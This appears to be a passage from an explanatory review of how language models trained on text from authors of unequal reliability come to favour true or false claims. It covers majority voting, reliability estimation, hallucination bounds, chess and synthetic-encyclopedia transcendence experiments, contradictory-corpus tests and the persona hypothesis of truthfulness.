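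Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, proposed that real language models do something like this. On this view, a model that predicts the next word in context can infer some of the beliefs and goals of the context's probable author, and its predictions then depend on what it inferred. In one of Andreas's examples, a text begins by presenting the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Very few people believe this, but to continue the text plausibly, a model has to work out what else someone who believed it would think.

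Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe both sets, including the propositions that contradict each other. Each article has one author and does not name the author's type. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small recurrent network, an older kind of language model, to predict them. Of the articles the network produced, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author.

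A probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the author's type 98% of the time, which may be about as well as any method could do. If the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, and each token is one proposition, an O-type author has a 1 in 16 chance of drawing the first five propositions from a single set. Those five tokens then look exactly like an A-type or B-type author's, which limits accuracy to about 98%. The network also used this information. When Andreas started it from the average internal state for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time.

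These authors are much simpler than real ones, who don't list random propositions. Andreas also discusses a more natural case, a network that Radford and colleagues trained on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One neuron in it could predict with 92% accuracy whether a reviewer's rating was high or low. This shows that a model can learn a hidden fact about an author from ordinary text. But reviews mainly express the reviewer's opinion of a product, and text usually gives weaker evidence of its author's expertise.

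Author inference also affects the text that follows the answer, because each word a model generates becomes part of the context for the next. In the corpus with experts, if the model happens to write "nothing happens", the chance that it is continuing an expert's document rises from 20% to 18/40, or 45%. If it writes "arthritis", the chance falls to 2/60, about 3%. The next medical claim is then more likely to be one a layperson would make, so a single wrong answer could lead to a whole paragraph of consistent errors.

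Andreas argues that if authors with incompatible beliefs wrote the corpus, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to believe anything about a given proposition, and that beliefs exist only for the authors it simulates in context. This seems right for the knuckle question, where the probability of the true answer varies between 29% and 71% with the style of the prompt. But nearly every author agrees that Paris is the capital of France. On such questions, every f_i in the mixture gives the same answer, so the model will be consistent whichever author it imitates. Andreas's conclusion therefore applies mainly to questions on which authors with different styles give different answers.

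### When a majority vote finds the truth

Zhang and colleagues point out that sampling at low temperature amounts to a majority vote among the authors. The best-known answer to whether such votes find the truth is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability p of choosing correctly, and the voters are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. If p is above one half, the majority's chance of being right increases as the group grows, approaching 100%.

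For example, let each voter be right 60% of the time. With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.6^3+3\times 0.6^2\times 0.4=0.216+0.432\approx 65\%$$

If voters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98%. When each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time, so it would be better to ask one person.

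This limit does not apply to the scattered case because there are seven possible answers. The right answer needs only more votes than any single rival, so 40% is enough when the others have 10% each. With the shared misconception, there are only two answers, and the right one loses 40% to 60%. More text of the same kind would make that result more certain.

Even when each voter is usually right, a majority vote may not be more accurate than a single voter if the voters are not independent. Suppose that 101 people each give the right answer 60% of the time, but only because they all repeat the same magazine. They are then all right or all wrong together, so the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as a single voter. Web authors constantly copy from each other, so the number of documents that make a claim is a poor guide to how many people checked it, even after deduplication.

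### Estimating reliability from agreement alone

Giving reliable authors more weight would help, and Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to measure reliability without knowing the correct answers. Their problem came from patient records, which contain measurement errors and where the patient's true answer may be unavailable.

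Dawid and Skene's method alternates between estimating the correct answers and estimating each rater's error rates. It can start by taking the majority vote on each question as a provisional answer. It then works out how often each rater departs from those answers and in what way, and uses these error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, so that reliable raters count for more. The new answers give new error rates, and the process repeats until the estimates settle, which Dawid and Skene describe as "slow but sure".

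A shortcut for three raters answering yes-or-no questions shows why their agreement rates contain the information needed. In this example, Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Cem 60%, and their errors are independent. Ana and Ben agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. Ana and Cem agree 58% of the time, and Ben and Cem 56%.

Someone who sees only these three percentages can recover the accuracies. Define a rater's edge as twice their accuracy minus one, so that a coin-flipper has an edge of 0 and a perfect rater an edge of 1. Twice the agreement rate of any pair, minus one, equals the product of their edges. The products are 0.48 for Ana and Ben, 0.16 for Ana and Cem, and 0.12 for Ben and Cem, which gives

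$$\text{Ana's edge}=\sqrt{\frac{0.48\times 0.16}{0.12}}=0.8$$

This corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. But an edge of −0.8 would fit the data equally well, and would mean that Ana is wrong 90% of the time and the other two are usually wrong as well. Agreement alone can't rule this out, so the method must assume that the raters are mostly better than chance.

It also requires the authors' errors to be independent. Suppose Ben and Cem read the same newsletter and give the same answer 100% of the time, and that answer is right 60% of the time. Each now agrees with Ana 58% of the time. The same calculation gives Ana an edge of √(0.16 × 0.16 / 1) = 0.16, for an estimated accuracy of 58%, and gives Ben and Cem an estimated accuracy of 100%. It ranks Ana last, although she is the only expert, because she is the only one who disagrees with the others.

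Training could lead a language model to approximate this algorithm, using styles of writing in place of named raters because it rarely sees an author's name attached to hundreds of answers. People who are right about knuckles are probably right more often about antibiotics too, so a model that tracked this pattern could better predict their next claim. The approximation would have the same weakness as the algorithm, because a large community with one consistent set of false beliefs would look like a group of reliable authors.

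### Whether scattered errors cost more to store

Nothing discussed so far implies that a model will favor true claims merely because they are true, but an argument from data compression might. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, bases this argument on the principle of minimum description length, which says that the best account of some data is the one that minimizes the total length of describing both the account and the data. The principle is relevant to language models because a predictor can also serve as a compression program. The better it predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to store it, so a lower cross-entropy loss means a shorter code.

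Imagine a corpus of algebra problems in which some answers follow the correct rule T₁ and others come from an alternative T₂. The description then has this length:

$$L(T_1)+L(T_2)+L(\{z_i\})+\sum_i L(a_i\mid T_{z_i})$$

L(T₁) and L(T₂) measure the space needed to store the two rules. Each z_i records which rule produced answer i, and the final sum is the space needed to store the answers once the rules are known.

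One of Krestnikov's false rules multiplies only the first term in a bracket, so that 3(2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5 instead of 6x + 15. A student who always does this makes coherent errors. The false rule is about as short as the correct one, and either rule can generate a thousand answers with no additional bits. Scattered errors follow no such rule, so each one has to be specified separately. If each wrong answer could be any of sixteen equally likely possibilities, it takes 4 bits to specify, and a thousand take 4,000.

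A model with limited capacity might save space by storing the correct rule well and the scattered errors badly. It would then give the correct answers more probability than their share of the text. By this argument, they would have no such advantage over a coherent false rule, which takes just as little capacity to store. The argument also assumes that storing z, the record of who follows which rule, takes capacity, but it takes none if something in the text, such as the author's style, already reveals the rule.

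This is a conjecture, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The formula describes an idealised learner that minimises total code length, while real training adjusts weights step by step and might not behave that way. More importantly, a model that can't predict which error comes next can still predict that some error will come. In the knuckle example, it can spread 60% of its probability over the six harms and leave 40% on the truth. Even if the conjecture is right, the advantage goes to whatever is easiest to compress, and the false claim "it causes arthritis" is no longer than the true claim "it does nothing".

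The conjecture is also easy to test badly. With scattered errors, a model that only copies the corpus frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 40% and each wrong answer 10%. A researcher who compares the right answer with just one wrong answer will find it four times as likely, and may mistake this for a preference for the truth. A fair test has to add up the probabilities of all the wrong answers and compare the total with their share of the corpus. Krestnikov, who ran tests of this kind, now treats compression as the motivation for the work rather than as a measured mechanism.

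### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that language models can make errors even without disagreement among authors. Their theorem, an earlier form of the result about birthdays by Kalai and colleagues, concerns arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from other facts. Their example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday.

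The proof relies on an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953 and that goes back to Alan Turing. If you collect facts at random from some source, the chance that the next one will be new to you is roughly the share of your collection that you have seen exactly once. Suppose half of all the lunch reports in a corpus appear once. About half of future lunch reports will then be new, and a calibrated model has to leave about half of its probability for reports it has never seen. It can't tell which of those are true, and false lunches vastly outnumber real ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. In the simplest version, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

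$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;\widehat{MF}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

MF is the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, and n is the number of training documents. For a billion documents, the last term is about 0.0002. The term before it is tiny whenever there are far more plausible falsehoods than facts.

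The theorem assumes that each document contains at most one such fact, that the training data contains no errors, and that the unseen statements are all equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. *Innovation* (2026), which restates the result, notes that without the frequency assumption the bound becomes empty once the corpus is large enough. The theorem also applies only to calibrated models. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything it had not memorised would not hallucinate, but it would predict ordinary text badly.

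The main implication is that a language model could still make things up even if its sources agreed. It invents details such as a person's lunch or birthday because it lacks the information, and neither taking a vote among authors nor judging their reliability can supply that information.

The theorem does not imply that a model must repeat the knuckle myth. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucinations about facts that appear many times, or about systematic facts such as arithmetic. Their setting also excludes conflict, because it assumes all training data is true. Kalai and colleagues later listed errors in the data as a separate cause of hallucinations, under the heading "Garbage in, Garbage out", but did not analyze it formally because they considered it self-evident. They expect errors in real data to push models' error rates above their lower bounds.

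In the theorem, "calibrated" means calibrated to the text, not to the facts. If 60% of the documents say arthritis, a model that gives arthritis a probability of 60% matches its corpus perfectly, but that probability is badly wrong as a forecast about people's hands. The two kinds of calibration coincide only if the share of authors who make a claim roughly matches how often such claims are true.

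Some learning theory allows for false training data. *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) studies a game in which an adversary lists the valid strings of an unknown language one by one, and an algorithm must eventually produce new valid strings. In the noisy version, the adversary may also insert a finite number of invalid strings. Because the list is infinite, the invalid share shrinks towards zero as the list grows. A web corpus is a harder case because new pages keep repeating old myths, so the proportion of errors need not fall as the corpus grows.

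Rare claims combine both problems. If only one document gives an obscure architect's birthday, and it gets the date wrong, the model has no other document to compare it with. The only evidence of the document's reliability is what kind of author seems to have written it.

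## Experiments with simulated experts: when a model outperforms its sources

Researchers can test the voting argument by training a model on authors whose skill they already know. Zhang and colleagues did this with chess players, and Abreu and colleagues did it with invented authors who write about an invented world. Both teams looked for transcendence, their term for a model that does better than every author it learned to imitate:

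$$R(\text{model})>\max_i R(f_i)$$

Here f_i is author i, and R is the average reward over a test, such as the share of questions answered correctly. Because R is an average, a model can transcend both a doctor and a mechanic on a test that mixes medicine and car repair and still be worse at medicine than the doctor.

### Chess players below a rating cap

Chess suits this kind of test because ratings measure skill and there are records of games at every level. Lichess, a free chess site, publishes its users' games, and Zhang and colleagues used about a billion of them from 2023. They trained three transformers (the type of neural network behind current language models) with 50 million parameters each. One learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and the third up to 1500. The average player is rated about 1500, so none of the models saw games by above-average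 players.

The models received each game as text, a list of moves such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" followed by the result, and learned to predict the next character. They never received the rules, the position of the pieces or the players' ratings.

Zhang and colleagues rated each model by having it play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program whose levels they had first rated on Lichess. A model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. They tested temperatures from 0.001, which is almost greedy decoding, to 1.5. Models exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts.

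| Highest rating in the training data | Model's rating at temperature 0.001 | Transcendence |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | about 1450 to 1500 | yes |
| 1300 | about 1500 | yes |
| 1500 | similar to the players in its data | no |

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the moves that produced the gain. They took 100 games by the model with the lowest cap, and at each turn compared the move it played at temperature 0.001 with 100 moves sampled at temperature 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the lower temperature raised the average chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. The chance of winning changed little in most positions, but rose by more than five percentage points in some. Avoiding one blunder can decide a game, so a small average gain could add hundreds of rating points.

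This pattern fits a majority vote. In a blog post about the study, Zhang and colleagues imagine a beginner playing in front of an auditorium of 1000-rated players, who all shout a move on each of his turns. Some will overlook an attack on his queen, but most won't overlook it at the same time, so he does well to play the move shouted loudest.

A vote can also cancel individual players' habitual mistakes. Suppose two players each find the best move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise make the same mistake every time, but each player's mistake is different. A model trained equally on both would give the best move a probability of 40% and each mistake 30%, so greedy decoding would always choose the best move, whereas with a model of either player alone it would always choose that player's mistake.

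The auditorium is only an analogy, because after about move 15 almost every position in the database is unique, so no group of players all faced it. The model has to use similar positions to estimate what such a group would do. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the model's activations, positions in which the same side was winning tended to lie close together. This suggests the model groups positions by something more useful than their exact moves.

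### Why the third model did not transcend

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of diversity. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, so a vote that removes those mistakes leaves play at about 1500. The same is not true of 1500-rated players compared with 2000-rated players, because average players presumably miss many of the same things.

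One of their theorems shows why the kind of mistake matters. It considers an author who gives a perfect answer with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise picks any answer at random. If ρ is 90% and there are 30 legal moves, one of them best, the best move has a probability of 13% and every other move has 3%. Greedy decoding would then play perfectly. The real models reached a rating of only about 1500, so either the players shared some mistakes instead of all erring at random, or the models failed to learn everything in the games.

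As evidence for their explanation, Zhang and colleagues measured how much players' moves varied in positions that came up more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. Their measure is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. The average fell as the cap rose.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Positions that recur so often come mainly from openings and endgames, and players may choose different moves without making different errors, for example when they prefer different good openings. The cap also sets only a maximum, so the third model's data still included the weaker players. The standard for success certainly changed, though, because transcendence compares the model with the best player in its data.

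The models' own limits could also explain the result. The two successful models stopped at about 1500, and the third did not get past its cap of 1500. All three were the same size and played without seeing the board, so 1500 may be about as well as such a model can play. Training a larger model on the same games, or the same model on stronger players, would help separate the explanations. Zhang and colleagues took the idea for the study from Maia 1, an earlier chess model with a different architecture. Maia 1 learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 and also plays at around 1500, which is some evidence against a ceiling specific to this design.

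Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise.

### An invented encyclopedia

A chess rating combines thousands of decisions. Abreu and colleagues, a team that includes several of the chess researchers, wanted to control what each author knew about each fact. They distinguish three routes to transcendence:

- Skill denoising: the authors write about the same things and make independent errors, which a vote removes.
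- Skill selection: the authors know different subjects, and the model answers each question as the people who know the subject would.
- Skill generalization: no single author can answer the question, but the model can combine what several of them know.

Abreu and colleagues built a knowledge graph, a network of entities joined by facts. They took the structure from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had a language model replace the real names with invented ones. The graph had about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts. Because the names were invented, a pretrained model could not already know the answers.

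Each simulated expert received its own copy of the graph, with errors added. Each error replaced one of the two entities in a fact with another of the same type, such as one country with another. The expert then wrote paragraphs of sentences like "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss", repeating any false facts in its copy. Abreu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on these paragraphs and asked it to complete every fact in the true graph.

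In the denoising experiment, all experts wrote about everything and made errors independently. When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts, the model got more than 80% of them right with greedy decoding. At temperature 1, the same model's accuracy stayed close to the experts' own level.

Having more experts helps because their errors scatter. With 100 experts, about 20 give the right answer to a typical question and the other 80 spread over many wrong ones. An exact vote among three experts would be right only about 23% of the time, assuming that wrong answers never coincide and ties break at random. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) found a similar pattern when teaching a simulated robot from demonstrators of unequal skill. When the demonstrators were poor, the method estimated their skill less accurately as their number fell.

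The 100 experts also produced ten million paragraphs about 25,000 entities, or roughly 400 paragraphs per entity and four from each expert. An obscure architect's birthday might be mentioned on only one or two web pages, which gives a model far fewer statements to compare.

### Experts who keep to their subject

Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts often share misconceptions, in which case a vote may fail. They propose selection to fix this. To test it, they divided the graph into 5,000 clusters of related facts and made each expert more accurate on some clusters than on others. On average, an expert knew only 1% or 10% of the graph, depending on the experiment.

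A parameter called α controlled how far experts kept to what they knew. When an expert wrote about an entity, it included each fact with probability

$$p=\alpha s+(1-\alpha)$$

where s is the expert's accuracy on that fact's cluster. Take an expert who is right 90% of the time in one field and 5% of the time in another. At α = 1, it includes 90% of the facts from the first field and 5% of those from the second. At α = 0.8, it includes 92% and 24%. At α = 0, it writes down everything, regardless of how little it knows.

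Abreu and colleagues varied α from 0.8 to 1. Accuracy rose with α, and with enough experts it was nearly perfect, even when each expert knew only 1% of the graph.

However, the setup is easier than the problem it addresses. Abreu and colleagues describe no step that gives several experts the same wrong answer, and they used greedy decoding by default. Voting could therefore explain some of the model's accuracy. Accuracy rose with α, which shows that staying on topic helped, but not that it can overcome a popular misconception.

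A simple calculation suggests that this would be hard. Suppose that one rheumatologist knows that cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis and 99 laypeople believe that it does, so that s is 1 for her and 0 for them. At α = 1, only she writes about the subject. At α = 0.9, each layperson has a 10% chance of mentioning it, which produces about ten false statements for each true one. True statements are the majority only if α is above about 0.99. If the laypeople made different errors instead of sharing one, her answer could still be the most common at much lower values of α.

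### The two-expert condition

Abreu and colleagues also prove a theorem about two authors, a and b. For a question x, let r_a and r_b be their expected rewards, and let g_a and g_b be the chances that text of this kind comes from each of them, so that g_a + g_b = 1. At temperature 1, an ideal model copies the mixture of the two authors, and its reward on x is

$$r_{\text{model}}=g_a r_a+g_b r_b$$

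To transcend, the model must beat both authors on average. Subtracting r_a from its reward leaves g_b(r_b − r_a), and subtracting r_b leaves g_a(r_a − r_b). The two requirements are therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[g_b(r_b-r_a)]>0\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbb{E}[g_a(r_a-r_b)]>0$$

where E is the average over the test questions. If both quantities are positive, so is their sum:

$$\mathbb{E}[(r_a-r_b)(g_a-g_b)]>0$$

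In words, each author must tend to supply more of the text on the questions they answer better than the other author does.

Suppose a test is half medicine and half car repair:

| | Medicine | Cars | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's accuracy | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Mechanic's accuracy | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Doctor's share of the text | 80% | 20% | |
| Model's accuracy at temperature 1 | 82% | 82% | 82% |

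The model scores higher overall than either author, but lower than each author in that author's own field. If both wrote equally about both subjects, it would score 70%, no better than either author. If the shares were reversed, so that each wrote mostly about the other's field, it would score 58%.

At temperature 1, the condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a sum can be positive when one of its parts is negative. Suppose the doctor is better at both subjects, scoring 90% in medicine and 80% on cars, while the mechanic scores 50% and 70%. The doctor writes 90% of the medical text and half of the text about cars. The left side of the condition is then 0.16, so the condition holds. But the model scores 86% in medicine and 75% on cars, an average of 80.5%. This is below the doctor's average of 85%, because at temperature 1 no mixture can beat an author who is best at every subject.

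The condition is not necessary at lower temperatures. In the denoising experiment, every expert was equally likely to write about every fact, which makes the left side zero for any pair, but greedy decoding still produced transcendence.

Abreu and colleagues summarise the requirement as experts writing more often about their own field than about others. The theorem's condition is slightly different, because g compares two authors on the same subject. Suppose a doctor writes 100 passages, all about medicine, and a beauty influencer writes 10,000, 5% of them about medicine. Both write mostly about what they know, but the influencer supplies five sixths of the medical text. In the experiments, each expert wrote the same number of paragraphs, so this problem could not arise in the same way.

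### Combining what different experts know

To test skill generalization, Abreu and colleagues used two-hop questions, which require two facts. One example is which award the screenwriter of a certain film received. In the test questions, one expert knew who wrote the film and another knew about the award, but none knew both facts. Each expert covered a single cluster and made no errors, so the experts never disagreed.

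The team trained a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 on six million paragraphs of single facts. To teach the model the form of the task, they also included as many as 80,000 two-hop examples that a single expert could answer. With all 80,000 examples, the model correctly answered 34% of the questions that crossed fields. The baseline was 20%, which could be achieved by simple shortcuts such as always naming the most common answer of the right type. Rephrasing the single-fact paragraphs in several ways raised the score to 37%, while rephrasing the two-hop examples made no difference.

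The score exceeded 60% when Abreu and colleagues had the model name the intermediate entity, here the screenwriter, before answering. They point out that this turns generalization into selection. Each step becomes a single-fact question that some expert has already answered in the training text.

Without the written step, the results fall well short of what theory might lead one to expect. Abreu and colleagues argue that a learner that prefers simple solutions should combine facts once it has enough two-hop examples. Memorising the examples requires one table entry for each, whereas combining requires one entry for each single fact, plus a fixed cost κ for looking things up twice. Combining is therefore simpler when

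$$|D|\ge|F|+\kappa$$

where |D| is the number of two-hop examples and |F| is the number of single facts. In their graph, |D| was 80,000 and |F| was about 54,500, so combining was the simpler solution unless κ exceeded about 25,500 entries. A learner that followed this rule and knew every single fact would have answered nearly all the test questions. The real model scored close to 100% on the single facts and still missed about two thirds of the combinations. By the operational definition of belief, it believed many of these facts only partly, since it could state them but often failed to draw inferences from them.

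### Real authors

Whether these results apply to a web corpus depends on how much people write outside their expertise and how often they make the same mistakes. Abreu and colleagues assume that experts are more likely to comment on their own subject and that non-experts often share misconceptions, but they don't measure either one.

The first assumption is plausible for technical subjects such as contract law, which few people without legal training write about at length. It is less plausible for health, diet, parenting and politics, where almost everyone has opinions and some experience. Laypeople so outnumber specialists that they could supply most of the text on these subjects, even if most of them mention the subjects only occasionally. The corpus audits can't settle this, because they don't measure what an author knows. A proper test would need to follow identifiable people across everything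 they write and check their accuracy inside and outside their field.

Sources' errors are probably more independent for some types of claim than for others. Greedy decoding should therefore help more with an architect's birth date, if enough sources give it, than with whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Machine-written pages could make errors less independent, because one chatbot's mistake may appear on many websites.

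Research on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's answers, has run into the same problem with shared errors. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows mathematically that when the weaker model's answers are systematically wrong, simply training on them does not lead the stronger model to the right ones, however much data it receives. In one of the paper's experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reports more encouraging results from small networks and artificial data. A student trained on 2,000 of a weaker model's answers eventually became more accurate than its teacher. But the paper also reports that continued training can lower a student's accuracy on new questions even as the student fits its teacher's answers more closely.

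## Experiments with contradictory corpora: when the true version wins

A vote among sources gives the right answer only if that answer is more common than any single wrong one. Several researchers have trained models on corpora that weaken or remove this advantage by mixing unlabeled true and false claims. Their experiments test whether models favor true claims for any reason other than frequency and, if they don't, what kind of clue lets them tell true claims from false ones.

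### Equal numbers of right and wrong answers

Krestnikov tested the case with the fewest clues, where nothing in the text identifies an author. Each corpus contains 5,000 mathematical problems, and each problem appears twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which gives 2x + 15. In the corpus with scattered errors, the wrong solution has a random error in one step and might end in 2x + 11. In the corpus with coherent errors, every wrong solution to this type of problem follows the same false rule, which here gives 2x + 5.

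Researchers usually score a model on such data by counting how often it gives the right answer a higher probability than one wrong answer. As in the knuckle example, this count favours the truth whenever errors are spread across many different wrong answers. Krestnikov's problems have 12 possible wrong answers on average, so a model that only copied the corpus frequencies would rank the right answer higher in nearly every comparison.

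Krestnikov therefore lists every wrong answer that the error generator could have produced for a problem and adds up their probabilities:

$$\text{share}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

A model that copies the corpus frequencies scores exactly 50%, however many forms the errors can take. The two measures give very different pictures of the same models:

| Model size (parameters) | Comparisons won, scattered errors | Share, scattered errors | Share, coherent errors |
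|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

Every model strongly prefers the truth by the first measure, but only the largest does by the second, with the truth nine percentage points ahead of scattered errors. The loss on this corpus is lowest at exactly 50%, so those nine points must come from some difference between a real network and an ideal learner, which Krestnikov's experiments don't identify.

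The smaller models' low shares are weak evidence that they prefer falsehoods, because a small model that hasn't learned the arithmetic spreads probability over many wrong answers, including ones it has never seen. Krestnikov estimated the size of this effect by training models on a related corpus with no errors, where the right answer should get nearly 100%. The 86-million-parameter model gave it 99.7%, but the smallest gave it only 64.1%. The small models could therefore prefer the truth without it showing up in their scores.

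With a second corpus, in which each problem appears with either a right solution or a wrong one, the result was 59.4% at 86 million parameters, and the preference was already visible at 12 million. The 86-million-parameter model also kept some preference for right answers when wrong solutions outnumbered right ones. With four different random errors for every correct solution, matching the corpus's proportions would give the right answer 20%, and the model gave it 36%. The figure was 31% on problems whose possible answers were all equally long, a fairer test because shorter answers tend to get more probability.

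Coherent errors lost no ground in the main experiments. The right answer's share was slightly below 50% mainly because the false answers were shorter, and on answers of equal length it was 49.3% at the largest size. When Krestnikov made the false rule more common than the correct one, the smallest model followed the majority. It preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions were false, and in 90% when 80% were. (Comparing two answers is fair here, because a single rule produces a single wrong answer.)

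Krestnikov found the same with Wikipedia paragraphs. Half of them were altered by consistent substitutions, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models preferred the true paragraph in only 46% to 49% of comparisons.

The difference also affected what the models wrote. With greedy decoding, the 86-million-parameter model solved 52.8% of test problems after training on scattered errors and 35.5% after training on coherent ones. Greedy decoding already favours the right answer when errors are scattered, so this gap can arise without a preference for the truth.

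### Which errors keep their share

One false rule gave a different result. It added a fixed number to the first multiplication in a problem and left the remaining steps correct. This error is fully coherent, yet the right answer's share was 62.6% at 3.5 million parameters and 55.6% at 86 million. Krestnikov has no measured explanation, so it remains unclear which properties of a false rule let it compete with the true one.

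Another experiment varied how predictable the errors were. It tested models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, built on the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, on problems they had not seen. In one corpus, the wrong answer was a random choice from about 17 possibilities. In another, it was the correct product plus one of ten fixed numbers, chosen according to the last digit of a number in the problem, so a model could learn to predict the error exactly. A third corpus used one false rule throughout.

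| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Share at 418 million | Share at 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8% | 56.6% |
| By one false rule | 50.2% | 49.3% |
| By the last digit of a number in the problem | 44.7% | 43.7% |

When the choice depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was between 48% and 49%. The true version therefore had an advantage only when the model couldn't predict the error.

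The results don't establish that models came to prefer the predictable errors. At 474 million parameters, the right answer still had 65% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the digit rule selects. Its overall share fell below 50% because the model also gave probability to other wrong answers, which could mean that it was less sure of the arithmetic. Krestnikov deleted the trained weights and saved only ratios of probabilities, which can't separate the two explanations. The corpora also contained different problems, so one may have been better for learning arithmetic than another.

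The current revision of this single-author preprint withdraws three claims from the first version. The first was that a model resists a false system more strongly the longer the system's description is. The evidence came from corpora that mixed several false rules. Going from one rule to two raised the percentage of comparisons won from 47% to 79%, but the right answer's share stayed at 48%. In a separate test, a false rule that stored 64 constants did no worse against the truth than one that stored 4. Krestnikov also withdrew the claim that coherent errors beat the truth, because that result was an effect of answer length, and the claim that models of every size prefer the truth to scattered errors. These corrections make the remaining results more credible, though the surviving effect is modest and the experiments cover little besides mathematics.

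### The persona hypothesis

The myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis is a coherent error, since everyone who believes it gives the same answer. If the truth has no advantage over such errors on its own, a model needs cues from the surrounding text to tell them apart. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that it can use similarities between reliable authors.

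No author is right about everything, but an author who is right about vaccines and another who is right about the climate may both write formally and agree on certain basic facts. If they do, a model can group them into a truthful persona and predict that a new author with the same features will be right about other subjects too. The hypothesis is that models infer from the context whether a truthful or an untruthful persona is writing and continue the text accordingly, and that they can do this only if the truthful authors in the training data have features in common.

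The second part requires control over the corpus, so Joshi and colleagues built a small one from arithmetic. Each line contains an author's name, an invented operator applied to two numbers, and the result. Every operator has a true and a false meaning. If the true meaning were addition and the false one subtraction, the true result for 3 and 2 would be 5 and the false result would be 1. Truthful authors use the true meaning between 80% and 100% of the time, and untruthful authors use it at most 20% of the time.

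In the main test, three authors wrote about all four operators and four others wrote about only three of them. The test measured what the model would predict when one of these four used the missing operator. One of them, here called Grace, had been right about all three operators, and another, here called Dan, had been wrong about all three. When two of the three complete authors were truthful and the third was not, the model extended the pattern to the missing operator, giving true answers for Grace and false answers for Dan.

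Joshi and colleagues then removed the personas. Each of the three complete authors was now right about two operators and wrong about the other two, with little overlap between them. The model had still seen true answers for every operator, but it no longer generalised consistently, and it gave false answers for Grace. The complete author whose record most resembled hers happened to be wrong about the missing operator. Because the data contained no group of generally reliable authors, an author's correct answers on three operators were no evidence that the same author would be right about the fourth.

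Probes gave a similar result. In a version with four authors, Joshi and colleagues trained probes on half of the operators to predict whether the model was about to answer truthfully, then tested them on the other half. The probes did better when the corpus contained a truthful persona. Without one, their success varied widely from run to run.

They also probed the model's activations for both answers just before it responded. A probe for the true answer was right at least 92% of the time, and a probe for the false answer at least 79%, whichever kind of author the line named. Control probes for the answer of an unrelated operator stayed below 48%. The model seems to compute both answers and then select the one that fits the author. If large models work this way, fine-tuning could make a model more truthful by changing which answer it selects, without teaching it new facts.

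The data differ from real text in two ways that matter here. Every line begins with its author's name, whereas a model trained on web text usually has to infer the author from the prose. The researchers also chose at random which meaning of each operator to call true, so nothing in the data marks either group of authors as reliable. If they had swapped the labels, the model would still have learned only that the authors fall into two groups.

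### Testing personas in a real model

To test the first part of the hypothesis, Joshi and colleagues used Alpaca, a version of Meta's Llama that Stanford researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They gave it TruthfulQA questions and trained a probe to predict, from the activations for the question alone, whether its answer would be truthful. The best probe reached an F1 score of about 65%. F1 combines the share of a classifier's detections that are correct with the share of actual cases it finds. The probe did better than guessing overall and in five of the six largest question categories, so it wasn't just learning which topics Alpaca was good at.

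The result shows that the question contains some information about whether the answer will be true, but not that the model is representing an author. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the probe picked up the style of the question or a false assumption in it. A question such as "What happens to you if you smash a mirror?" sounds like something a superstitious person would ask, but it is also easy to get wrong.

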